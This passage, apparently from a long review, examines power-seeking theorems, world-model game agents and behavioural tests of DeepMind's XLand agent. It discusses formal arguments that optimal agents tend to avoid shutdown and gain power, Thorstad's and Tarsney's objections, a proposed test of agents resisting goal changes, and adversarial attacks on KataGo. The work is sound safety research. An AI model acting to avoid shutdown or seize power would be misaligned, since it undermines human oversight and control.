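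Games also fit the theorem's assumptions only loosely. No move leads from checkmate back to the opening unless a new match begins, and an opponent who learns will change the probabilities. The theorem covers different goals within one environment, whereas a general game player also meets new rules. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. That takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. Playing many games therefore seems to require more understanding than pursuing many goals in one environment, but again the requirement is for knowledge.

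### Two doors and the power-seeking theorems

Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off was informal, and critics replied that it projected human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the dispute with proofs. They consider agents that follow an optimal policy in an environment with finitely many states, where each state has its own reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

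In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads only to end state A, while the right door leads to a corridor from which the agent can choose end state B, C or D. We don't know the agent's reward function, so we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are behind the right door, so the right door is best in three quarters of the draws.

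The same result follows from counting. Start with any reward function that makes A best, and swap A's reward with each of the others in turn:

| Rewards | A | B | C | D | Best door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Left |
| Swap A and B | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Right |
| Swap A and C | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| Swap A and D | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Right |

In these theorems, "most" is a count over all the ways of assigning the same set of rewards to different states. Turner and colleagues show that at least as many of these assignments favour the choice with more options as favour the choice with fewer. For example, every reward function that favours the left door has three variants that favour the right, which offers more options.

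They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that has gone left has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, while an agent in the right-hand corridor has 3/4, the average of the best of three.

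Shutdown resembles the left door because an agent that has shut down stays in one state forever. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time and can settle in several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, they keep the game's mechanics but vary the reward function. For most reward functions, it is best not to run straight into a ghost, because a living Pac-Man can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

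The result concerns where agents end up, so a robot may still pause anywhere on the way. In some environments, gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. The effect also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0 it considers only its next state, so with rewards drawn as before, each door is equally likely to be best.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe, and they do not establish when power-seeking would take power away from others. Designers also choose rewards on purpose, so a real reward function is not a random draw. Designers who want the agent in A will put the highest reward there.

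### Retargetability

Few real agents are optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. It considers any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. Roughly, the procedure is *retargetable* from A to a larger set of outcomes if rearranging the setting can always switch its choice from A to something in that set. If each setting that leads to A can be rearranged in n separate ways to do this, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to A. In the two-door example, n is 3.

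A procedure can be retargetable with very little goal-directedness. One procedure in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks a final outcome at random. Both are retargetable, and both usually choose from the larger set. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable. So if a system tends to end up where it has more options, we can't conclude that it wants more options, or that it wants anything at all.

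Skill matters more. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to cross many dangerous rooms before finding much reward. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm for Atari games, explored too poorly to train a policy that leaves the first room, whatever the reward for items elsewhere, so its training was not retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and should be more retargetable still.

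Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm is more useful if it can train an agent for any task. If so, general competence and power-seeking tendencies would grow together. But the retargetability they describe is a property of the training process, and the trained agent may not have it. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm works for three games, but each trained player can play only one. A goal-conditioned agent is also retargetable after training, because its user can change the goal.

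### Shutdown and what training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether these incentives survive training. Training rewards an agent only in the situations it meets, so many reward functions fit that experience equally well. Suppose the agent faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar show that if a reward function favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours carrying on. The swap leaves all the rewards from training unchanged.

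The swap is lopsided because in this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Suppose γ = 0.9, shutdown has a reward of 1, the recurring state has a reward of 0, and the agent can reach either immediately. Shutting down is then worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0. After the swap, carrying on earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. If the recurring state instead starts with a reward of 0.2 per step, carrying on is worth 2 before the swap and 10 after it, so the agent prefers carrying on both times. In this example the swap can turn an agent away from shutdown but not towards it. The argument needs a high enough discount factor, because an agent that heavily discounts future rewards gains little from repeated ones.

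This is a useful step towards real systems, but a swap shows only that the training rewards do not rule out shutdown avoidance. The learning algorithm may favour some of the reward functions that fit its experience, such as simpler ones, so counting the functions does not show how likely it is to settle on each. A trained network also may not follow any reward function at all. Turner and Tadepalli note that reward shapes a network during training but does not guarantee that the network will try to maximise reward in new situations.

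### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems do not support the fears attached to them. Much of the argument depends on separating three claims: power may help with many goals, agents may pursue power, and agents may pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. An agent with several goals can decline a means that would serve many of them. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

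Defenders can accept all this and reply that an agent may seek power simply because power is useful, unless it has a goal that counts against doing so. The disagreement is then about whether training reliably instils goals of that kind.

Thorstad expects the range of goal misgeneralization to narrow as capable systems meet more environments. If this is right, breadth should make general players safer. But the paper's evidence is mostly anecdotal. When GPT-4o was told to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. A refusal in conversation shows the model can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do over a long task.

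Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seizing power. Although an agent that already wanted to disempower people would resist shutdown, an agent could resist it without going on to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents will go on to accumulate resources at others' expense, and Thorstad is right that they don't prove it. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. One could reply that people who control the off switch threaten the agent's options, but that argument depends on particular circumstances and doesn't follow from the theorems.

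One objection to counting states is a thought experiment in which the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so the counting argument implies that most reward functions should send the agent there. If they do, adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If they don't, because a sensible agent sees that all of Dreamland is much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

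In the two-door example, we could divide A into five rooms that differ only in which sheep the agent counts. With an independent reward for each room, the left door now wins five draws in eight. If the five rooms must share one reward because their differences are trivial, the left door still wins only one draw in four. A defender of the theorem can answer that the futures open to a working agent differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas Dreamland's states do not. I find this convincing as far as it goes, but it makes the theorem depend on a judgement about which differences matter, and symmetry alone can't provide one.

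Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Someone who values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 is not lucky to have avoided the reverse. Listing more crimes increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but makes nobody more likely to commit one. Defenders can reply that the counting describes an observer's ignorance of an agent's goals, not a cause of its behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar's swap also gives one reason to take some rearrangements seriously, since they fit the training rewards equally well, but neither reply shows that every rearrangement is equally likely.

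### When power can be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and finds some truth in the claim. It uses decision trees that end after finitely many steps, which suit games better than endless streams of reward. At each point the agent has a set of *lotteries* available, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules nothing out and makes complete indifference infinitely unlikely.

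Tarsney then compares positions in four ways:

| Position 1 has more power than position 2 if... | How often a random agent picks position 1 |
|---|---|
| it offers every lottery that position 2 offers, and more | More often than not |
| it also offers a small shift in any direction from each of those lotteries | Always, with probability 1 |
| it offers all those lotteries and more once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
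| it also offers the small shifts after relabelling | More often than not |

Survival fits the top row if a surviving agent can do nothing and get the same results as if it had been destroyed. Free information fits loosely too, because an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney also shows that these preferences can justify a sacrifice, since nearly every randomly chosen agent will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that allows shifts in every direction.

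Real choices are seldom that simple, because most moves close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. A case with four outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and give each of the other three a 1/3 chance. In another, it can give any one outcome a 1/2 chance and each of the other three a 1/6 chance.

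An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. The first agent does better with the power to prevent the worthless outcome, and the second with the power to bring about the one it values. We can't say which position has more power until we know something about the agent's goals. The same problem may help explain why mobility was a good guide in some competition games and a poor one in others.

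The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position serves any goal better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict more about an agent with a real chance of controlling everything than about an agent with many rivals, for which seeking power requires sacrifices and is risky.

This defence is narrower than its title might suggest. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals, and leaves open when gaining power means taking it from someone else. For example, if everyone in a group would happily accept whatever pizza anyone suggested, each person would have absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. An agent might also be averse to seeking power. Tarsney answers that, if we know nothing about its preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely.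 That is fair for a random agent, but designers can try to train an agent to have the aversion.

### Does a player with many goals fit the theorems better?

The world-model theorem applies to agents that can pursue many different goals. A narrow player pursues only one, so we can't offer it the series of different bets that the proof requires. It may still have an excellent world model, as AlphaZero does when it searches with the rules of chess, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. The goal-conditioned XLand agent is closer to what the theorem describes, but nobody has shown that it keeps its failure rate low on long sequences of subgoals.

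The power-seeking theorems are a more complicated case. We know a narrow player's goal, so we don't need to average over goals. If A has the highest reward, a well-trained player goes left every time, even though it would go right under most other goals. If a player receives a new goal in each match, we could observe the average. Over a thousand matches with freshly drawn rewards, an optimal player goes right about 750 times.

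The general player goes left in the other 250 matches, precisely when A is best. It keeps its options open only as a means to whatever goal it has received and has no standing preference for doing so, though an observer might conclude otherwise. In this sense, a general player can show more instrumental behaviour than a narrow one without being any more goal-directed.

The shutdown result applies least well to game players, because it assumes rewards that continue forever. The theorems can explain why a player avoids an early dead end within a game, but a goal that covers only one match gives the player no reason to stay switched on afterwards.

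Broad training could matter when a player has to act before it learns its goal. Suppose it must choose a door before seeing the rewards. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, going left to A earns 0.5 on average, while going right, which keeps more options open, earns 0.75. Training on many such matches should therefore teach the player always to go right, while training only on matches where A is best would teach it to go left. Keeping its options open makes sense while the rewards are unknown, but if the player still went right after seeing that A was best, the preference would have become a habit that reduces its reward. The theorems do not show whether training would produce that habit, because that depends on how the network learns.

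## The performance record of agents that learn a model of the game

From 2017 to 2023, DeepMind researchers built a series of game-playing agents with less and less built-in knowledge of the games. AlphaZero had the rules of each game. MuZero learned its own substitute for the rules and used it to plan. The Dreamer agents learned a simulation of the game and practised inside it.

### AlphaZero still needed the rules

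AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Tree search uses these outputs to find better moves than the network would choose alone. Starting from random play, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the final results. Silver and colleagues report that in 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, and won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. It beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program built for Go, by 60 games to 40.

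The search relied on the rules to determine the position after each move, the legal moves there and whether the game was over. A programmer can easily supply an exact simulator for chess, but most problems outside board games come without one.

### MuZero's three functions

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

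- The *representation* function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 Atari screens, into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, which estimates the reward still to come: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

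To choose a move, MuZero computes s⁰ from what it has seen and runs Monte Carlo tree search on hidden states. Suppose a simulation tries two actions with predicted rewards of 0 and 10, and the prediction function gives the resulting state a value of 50. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, this line of play scores 0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50 ≈ 59.7.

MuZero trains on stretches of recorded play. It feeds the actions from each stretch through the dynamics function for five steps, then adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions move closer to the observed rewards, the later results and the search's choices. The hidden states do not have to resemble the board. MuZero still receives the legal moves in the actual position, but not in the positions it simulates.

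MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games. Researchers usually report Atari results as human-normalised scores, which *JEDI* (2026), a paper on a newer world-model agent, defines as

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

MuZero's median human-normalized score was 2,041%, meaning that in a typical game it beat random play by about 20 times as much as the human testers did. The best earlier agent, R2D2, had a median of 1,921% without using a model of the game.

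### Dreamer's imagined rollouts

A learned model can also provide practice. SimPLe, which *World Models* (2026) credits as the first agent to do this at scale from images, alternated between collecting 6,400 real Atari frames and training on 16,000 imagined sequences. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, developed the idea much further with DreamerV3. It has a world model, an *actor* that serves as its policy, and a *critic* that estimates future reward. Training on an *imagined rollout* works like this:

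1. The world model compresses a recorded moment of past play into a compact state.
2. The actor chooses an action.
3. The world model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the game continues.
4. The actor and the world model repeat this until the sequence is 16 steps long.
5. The critic estimates the reward that would follow after the last step.
6. Training makes the actor more likely to take actions that led to more reward than the critic expected, and corrects the critic.

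Meanwhile, the actor plays the real game without looking ahead, and the world model learns from the results.

Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks, including robot control and 3D mazes, and usually beat methods designed for those specific tasks. On Atari it outscored MuZero with a fraction of the computing power. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a planned sequence of lessons. Every copy that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or nine days on one graphics processor. They made blocks easier to break, as earlier researchers had.

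Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so DreamerV3's imagined rollouts cover less than a second of play, whereas an experienced person needs about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic estimates rewards beyond the rollout, but with a discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for only about 5% of its full value. The task makes up for this by rewarding a sequence of 12 items that leads to the diamond, so DreamerV3 never has to work back from a distant goal.

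*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that doesn't play Minecraft itself during training. It learns a world model and a first policy from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, then improves the policy by practising inside the world model. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but no earlier agent trained only on recordings had found any. An agent that started from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and learned to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

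### One algorithm, many separate players

Like AlphaZero, MuZero and DreamerV3 are general algorithms that work for many games but train a new network for each one, using that game's reward. The computer scientist Keyon Vafa, quoted by Scientific American (2025), described the DreamerV3 work as training "a single algorithm" to perform well across diverse tasks. Hafner and colleagues leave training a single world model for many domains to future research.

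Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, argues that a generalist agent should reuse its knowledge instead of learning a separate model for every task. This is difficult. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, trained one MuZero-style network on eight Atari games. It soon mastered Pong, but in Seaquest, which requires much more exploration, its performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Many of the network's units had become almost inactive. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to easy games dominating the updates, and to updates that improve play in one game making it worse in another. Telling the network which game it was playing did not prevent the collapse.

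A mixture of experts helped most. This architecture sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks. The resulting agent, ScaleZero, had a mean human-normalised score of 0.39 on 26 Atari games, compared with 0.38 for 26 separately trained agents. Both scores are far below the human level of 1, but sharing a network no longer reduced skill. However, different games can use different subnetworks, so ScaleZero may be partly a collection of narrow players.

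| Agent | What it receives | How it chooses a move | What one network covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Rules and practice | Search with the exact rules | One game |
| MuZero | Practice and the current legal moves | Search with a learned model | One game |
| DreamerV3 | Practice | Policy alone | One task |
| Dreamer 4 | Recordings of human play | Policy alone, given a task | 20 Minecraft tasks |
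| ScaleZero | Practice | Search with a learned model | 26 Atari games |

Other researchers are giving agents goals in words. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a single agent that trains on tasks from several domains and receives language about the task as input. The main experiments limit the agent to only 10 million interactions.

### Is the finished agent more goal-directed?

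AlphaZero and MuZero play Go about equally well, and both learn it from wins and losses. Learning a model of the game lets MuZero's method work in more games, but a MuZero agent trained on Go plays only Go, has the same goal as AlphaZero, and pursues it no more consistently.

MuZero is harder to redirect to a new goal than CadiaPlayer, which took its goal from the rules of each match. MuZero's model predicts reward and value as they were defined in training, and its hidden states may omit information that matters only for other goals.

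DreamerV3's world model is less tied to one goal. Hafner and colleagues found that the agent's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct what it sees, and much less on learning to predict reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that the same world model can generate rollouts for different policies and objectives. But the actor has learned to earn one reward, and if that reward changed, the actor would behave as before until someone retrained it.

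Dreamer 4 takes a goal as an input. Its network is designed so that the current task affects the agent's actions but cannot directly affect the world model's predictions, which is how a goal-conditioned agent should work. Without this separation, the model might learn that an agent looking for diamonds tends to find them, whatever it does. However, much of the long-range planning comes from the researchers, who prompt the agent with a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond. A better test of goal-directedness would give the agent only the last task and check whether it still gathered wood and iron.

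In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earns rewards for items on the way to the diamond, such as wood and iron, and Dreamer 4 receives such items as tasks. The designers therefore supplied these aims, as with mobility in the competition programs, although gathering wood and iron could look like instrumental behaviour because they are useful for many goals in the game.

High skill doesn't show that an agent plans. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes MR.Q, a much simpler method that doesn't train on imagined rollouts, as competitive with DreamerV3. MuZero plays Atari well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following its policy network. Such a network might still plan internally, as some game-playing networks seem to, but its scores don't show whether it does.

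### Exploiting errors in the model

Unlike a game's rules, a learned model can be wrong, and an agent that maximises predicted reward will tend to find errors that raise the prediction. Suppose the model of a racing game wrongly predicts that a car can drive through a barrier. Training inside the model will favour this shortcut, but the car will crash in the real game.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when there are many possible policies. It also derives a safe horizon, a planning distance within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of the problem.

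The crashing car has the correct goal but makes a false prediction, though from outside it might look like goal misgeneralization, as if the car had learned to aim for barriers. If the designers corrected the model and retrained the policy, the car would stop crashing, whereas an agent with the wrong goal would use the better model to pursue that goal more effectively. The distinction is less clear when the agent also learns to predict reward, as MuZero and DreamerV3 do, because an agent that trains on a mistaken reward predictor is in effect training for a different goal.

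Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that for one standard training method, reward noise that averages to zero makes the updates more variable but does not bias them, and extra rollouts reduce the variability. Extra rollouts would not help with the barrier, because the model makes the same mistake every time.

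### Long horizons and unfamiliar states

Small errors also accumulate. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 16-step rollout has an 85% chance of being error-free, and a 200-step rollout only 13%. The policy makes this worse because it determines which states the agent visits. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. One remedy is to keep updating the model with the new policy's experience.

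MuZero's results suggest that the accuracy of the learned model matters. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet it played about as well as AlphaZero, which has a perfect model of the game, even when both searched for ten seconds. In Atari, its scores rose until about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that its Atari models were less accurate than its Go model.

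A person who plays inside a learned model of Minecraft can see some of its errors. In the Dreamer 4 tests, a player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's world model and five in Oasis, the best competing model. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model soon generated large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

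The model also made poor predictions in the Nether, Minecraft's fiery underworld, when it had trained only on the game's ordinary landscapes. Adding videos of the Nether and another unusual region to the training data improved its predictions a great deal, even though the videos came without any record of the players' actions.

An agent does not always exploit its model's errors, at least over short horizons. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated control task, and found only small differences. The paper suggests this is likely because the agent looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan at every step.

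### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A player with a perfect model of the game can still fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by playing itself and searches with the exact rules. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

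*Adversarial policies in Go* describes an opponent that won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, yet lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. The strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy, and it also beats other superhuman Go programs. Searching more positions helped KataGo somewhat, but it still lost 72% of games when it examined 10 million per move.

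Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. Each defended program usually beat the original attacker, but freshly trained attackers found new weaknesses, most of them variations on the ring. With the defenders examining 65,536 positions per move, the new attackers won:

- 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, which had practised on examples of the attack
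- 42% against a program that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence
- 78% against a somewhat weaker program with a different network architecture, a vision transformer

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round program when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. *Beyond the Board* reports a similar pattern for KataGo's December 2023 network, which lost 65% of games to another attacker at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536. No defence stopped attackers that could adapt, although any one fixed attack was easy to block.

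These losses look like failures of skill rather than signs of a different goal, because KataGo had the right rules and reward but its network wrongly evaluated which stones were safe. The losses still limit what we can predict from knowing that a program plays to win. By Shah's criterion, a goal-directed player should do whatever best achieves its goal in new situations, and KataGo fails to do this in positions that most amateurs can handle.

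The Go attacks and model exploitation probably have a common cause. An agent learns most about the states its own policy visits, but an opponent in Go, or the agent's own search for reward in imagination training, can lead it to states it knows less well. With exact rules, using more computing power to search longer can reveal that a group of stones is in danger, but with a faulty model it can also find more errors to exploit.

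Broader training might help by exposing a player to more varied situations, but adding games may not be the right way to broaden it. Learning chess and shogi as well would not obviously teach a Go program to recognize when a ring of its stones is about to be captured. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is at fault, because a player that meets only copies of itself has little reason to explore unusual strategies. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents.

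## Behavioural tests of agents trained on many games at once

DeepMind's XLand agent, published in 2021, trained on about 700,000 games with a changing set of other players, so it met more surprises than a Go program that plays only copies of itself. Its playing ability is now mostly of historical interest, but Stooke and colleagues also tested behaviour that scores alone don't show: how it responded when its goal changed halfway through a game and when another player wanted the same object.

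### Goals made of simple facts

An XLand game takes place in a walled 3D world with ramps, floors at several heights and loose objects. The agent sees the world in first person and can pick up objects. It also carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting point. A game lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes.

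Goals use four relations: being near something, being on a floor, seeing something and holding something. Applying these to the players, floors and coloured objects gives 212 yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*. Predicates joined by "and" form an *option*, and a goal is one or more options joined by "or". In hide and seek, each player's goal needs one predicate: "I see my opponent" for the seeker and "my opponent does not see me" for the hider.

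With three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player XLand games. The games are somewhat less varied than that number suggests, because they all have the same controls and physics, and a goal depends only on the current state. This means an XLand goal can't require things to happen in a particular order, unlike the goals in the world-model theorem.

### Five generations of training

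Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The training system therefore kept a task only if the agent rarely scored highly on it, the agent reliably beat a player that acted at random, and the random player did badly. As the agent improved, harder tasks passed the filter.

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each starting by partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations earned reward for making their goal true, then for making it false again, and so on, which encouraged them to move things around. The last three trained on the ordinary reward, under which an agent that can't see its reward risks losing it by touching anything.

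The test set combined each of 1,678 pairings of a world and a game with each of seven co-players, giving 11,746 tasks. Neither the worlds nor the games had appeared in training. Some tasks offer far more reward than others, so Stooke and colleagues scored each agent against the best combination of agents they had trained for the task's goal.

| | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
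| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The final agent earned some reward in every task that a person could solve. Nearly all the other tasks required it to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor, which is usually impossible if that player doesn't cooperate.

### How the agent compares ways to succeed

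When a goal has several options, the agent has to decide which to pursue. Part of its network, the goal-attention module, does this at every time step:

1. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, summarises what the agent has seen so far. It does not receive the goal.
2. The module combines this summary with the whole goal, and separately with each option.
3. For each combination, it estimates how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing that goal or option until the end of the game.
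4. It passes on a blend weighted towards the combination with the highest estimate, and the agent acts on that.

For a perfect player, a goal with several options is worth at least as much as its best option, because the player can ignore the others. If the estimates are 300 for the first option, 420 for the second and 380 for the whole goal, the last figure must be too low. The agent's estimates followed this rule about 90% of the time on goals with several options. This result measures coherence in the agent's estimates, not its actions, and the designers had trained the agent directly to follow the rule.

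In one recorded game, the agent's options included putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. At first it could see the floor but not the sphere, and its estimates favoured the floor. About 2.5 seconds in, the sphere came into view and the estimate for that option jumped. The agent then took the pyramid to the sphere instead, changing its plan while keeping the same goal, as a coherent agent should.

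However, the designers built the comparison into the network, so the agent didn't acquire this ability just by playing many games. Replacing the comparison module with a simpler design lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 30%.

### Changing the goal mid-game

During training, the agent's goal never changed within a game. Stooke and colleagues changed it partway through 500 test tasks, which had single-predicate goals and a second player that stood still. The agent played for 450 steps with one goal, then for 900 more with another. For comparison, they repeated the test but wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed. The agent scored almost exactly the same on the second goal with or without the memory wipe.

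The supplied goal therefore controls what the agent does. An agent that kept pursuing the first goal would have scored worse. In the terms of the power-seeking theorems, the agent is retargetable after training, even mid-game.

The result is less conclusive about whether small traces of the old goal remain. The agent that kept its memory had already spent 450 steps in the room, which should have helped it find things. A slight tendency to keep pursuing the old goal could have cancelled out any benefit. More likely, the goals were so simple that knowing the room helped little. The design also makes switching easy, because the agent's memory forms without reference to the goal. Stooke and colleagues suggest this may be why the agent adapts so readily.

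The experiment does not test whether the agent would resist a change of goal, because the agent had no warning of the change and no action in XLand affects which goal it receives.

A test of whether an agent resists goal changes would have to give it experience of such changes, a warning before each one, and a way to block it, such as a button some distance away. The agent would have to give up a few steps of reward to press the button. The result would still depend on how training scored the steps after a change. An agent that earns reward for whichever goal is current has no reason to protect the old one, unless the new one is harder.

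### Ramps, cubes and chasms

Some of the 42 tasks that Stooke and colleagues designed by hand put the agent in situations that could not occur in training. In one, it had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but there was no ramp. The agent walked around and threw objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

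This looks like deliberate toolmaking, but Stooke and colleagues also offer a more modest explanation, that the agent just moves objects around when it has no better strategy. The slab may have landed there by luck. The freezing is harder to attribute to luck, since it came at the right moment and made the slab usable. Still, this is a single case, and the agent failed in worlds where it needed to build several ramps.

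Another puzzle required a black cube and a yellow cube each to be near a purple one, but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them. After about 50 seconds it found a correct arrangement and stopped. It can't observe its reward, so it must have recognised success by comparing what it saw with its goal. A fixed routine for moving cubes would not have stopped at the right moment.

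The agent did worse when an object lay beyond a chasm. It should have built a ramp across, but it fell in and could not get out. Training had never included a place the agent couldn't escape.

The theorems behind the argument about instrumental behaviour imply that for most goals, the best policy avoids dead ends. The XLand agent had trained on a huge number of goals, yet it walked into a dead end because doing so had never lowered its reward in training. Training on more goals does not teach an agent to keep its options open if nothing it does in training can remove them.

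The agent also failed at a task that required a little manipulation. Its goal was to get another player onto a particular floor, and that player's policy was to stay close to the agent, so the agent only had to walk there and wait. It never tried this. Because it can't see other players' goals, it would have needed to experiment to discover that the other player was following it. After 30 minutes of extra training on the task, it consistently led the other player to that floor.

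These look like failures of competence. The agent did not skilfully pursue some other goal, as it would in a case of goal misgeneralization.

### Avoiding some players and dominating others

For the social tests, Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the fifth-generation agent at regular intervals during training and had each copy play itself and all the others. The copies had never trained against one another.

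In the first test, an agent could earn reward by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on the orange floor. The other player wanted the yellow sphere on a different floor. The spheres were equally far away, so the only reason to prefer the purple one was to avoid a struggle. The longer the agent had trained, the more often it avoided the struggle when playing a copy of itself, though this did not clearly increase its reward. Copies from early in training, which did not avoid conflict, earned less the longer their opponents had trained.

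The second test was a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Agent dominates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

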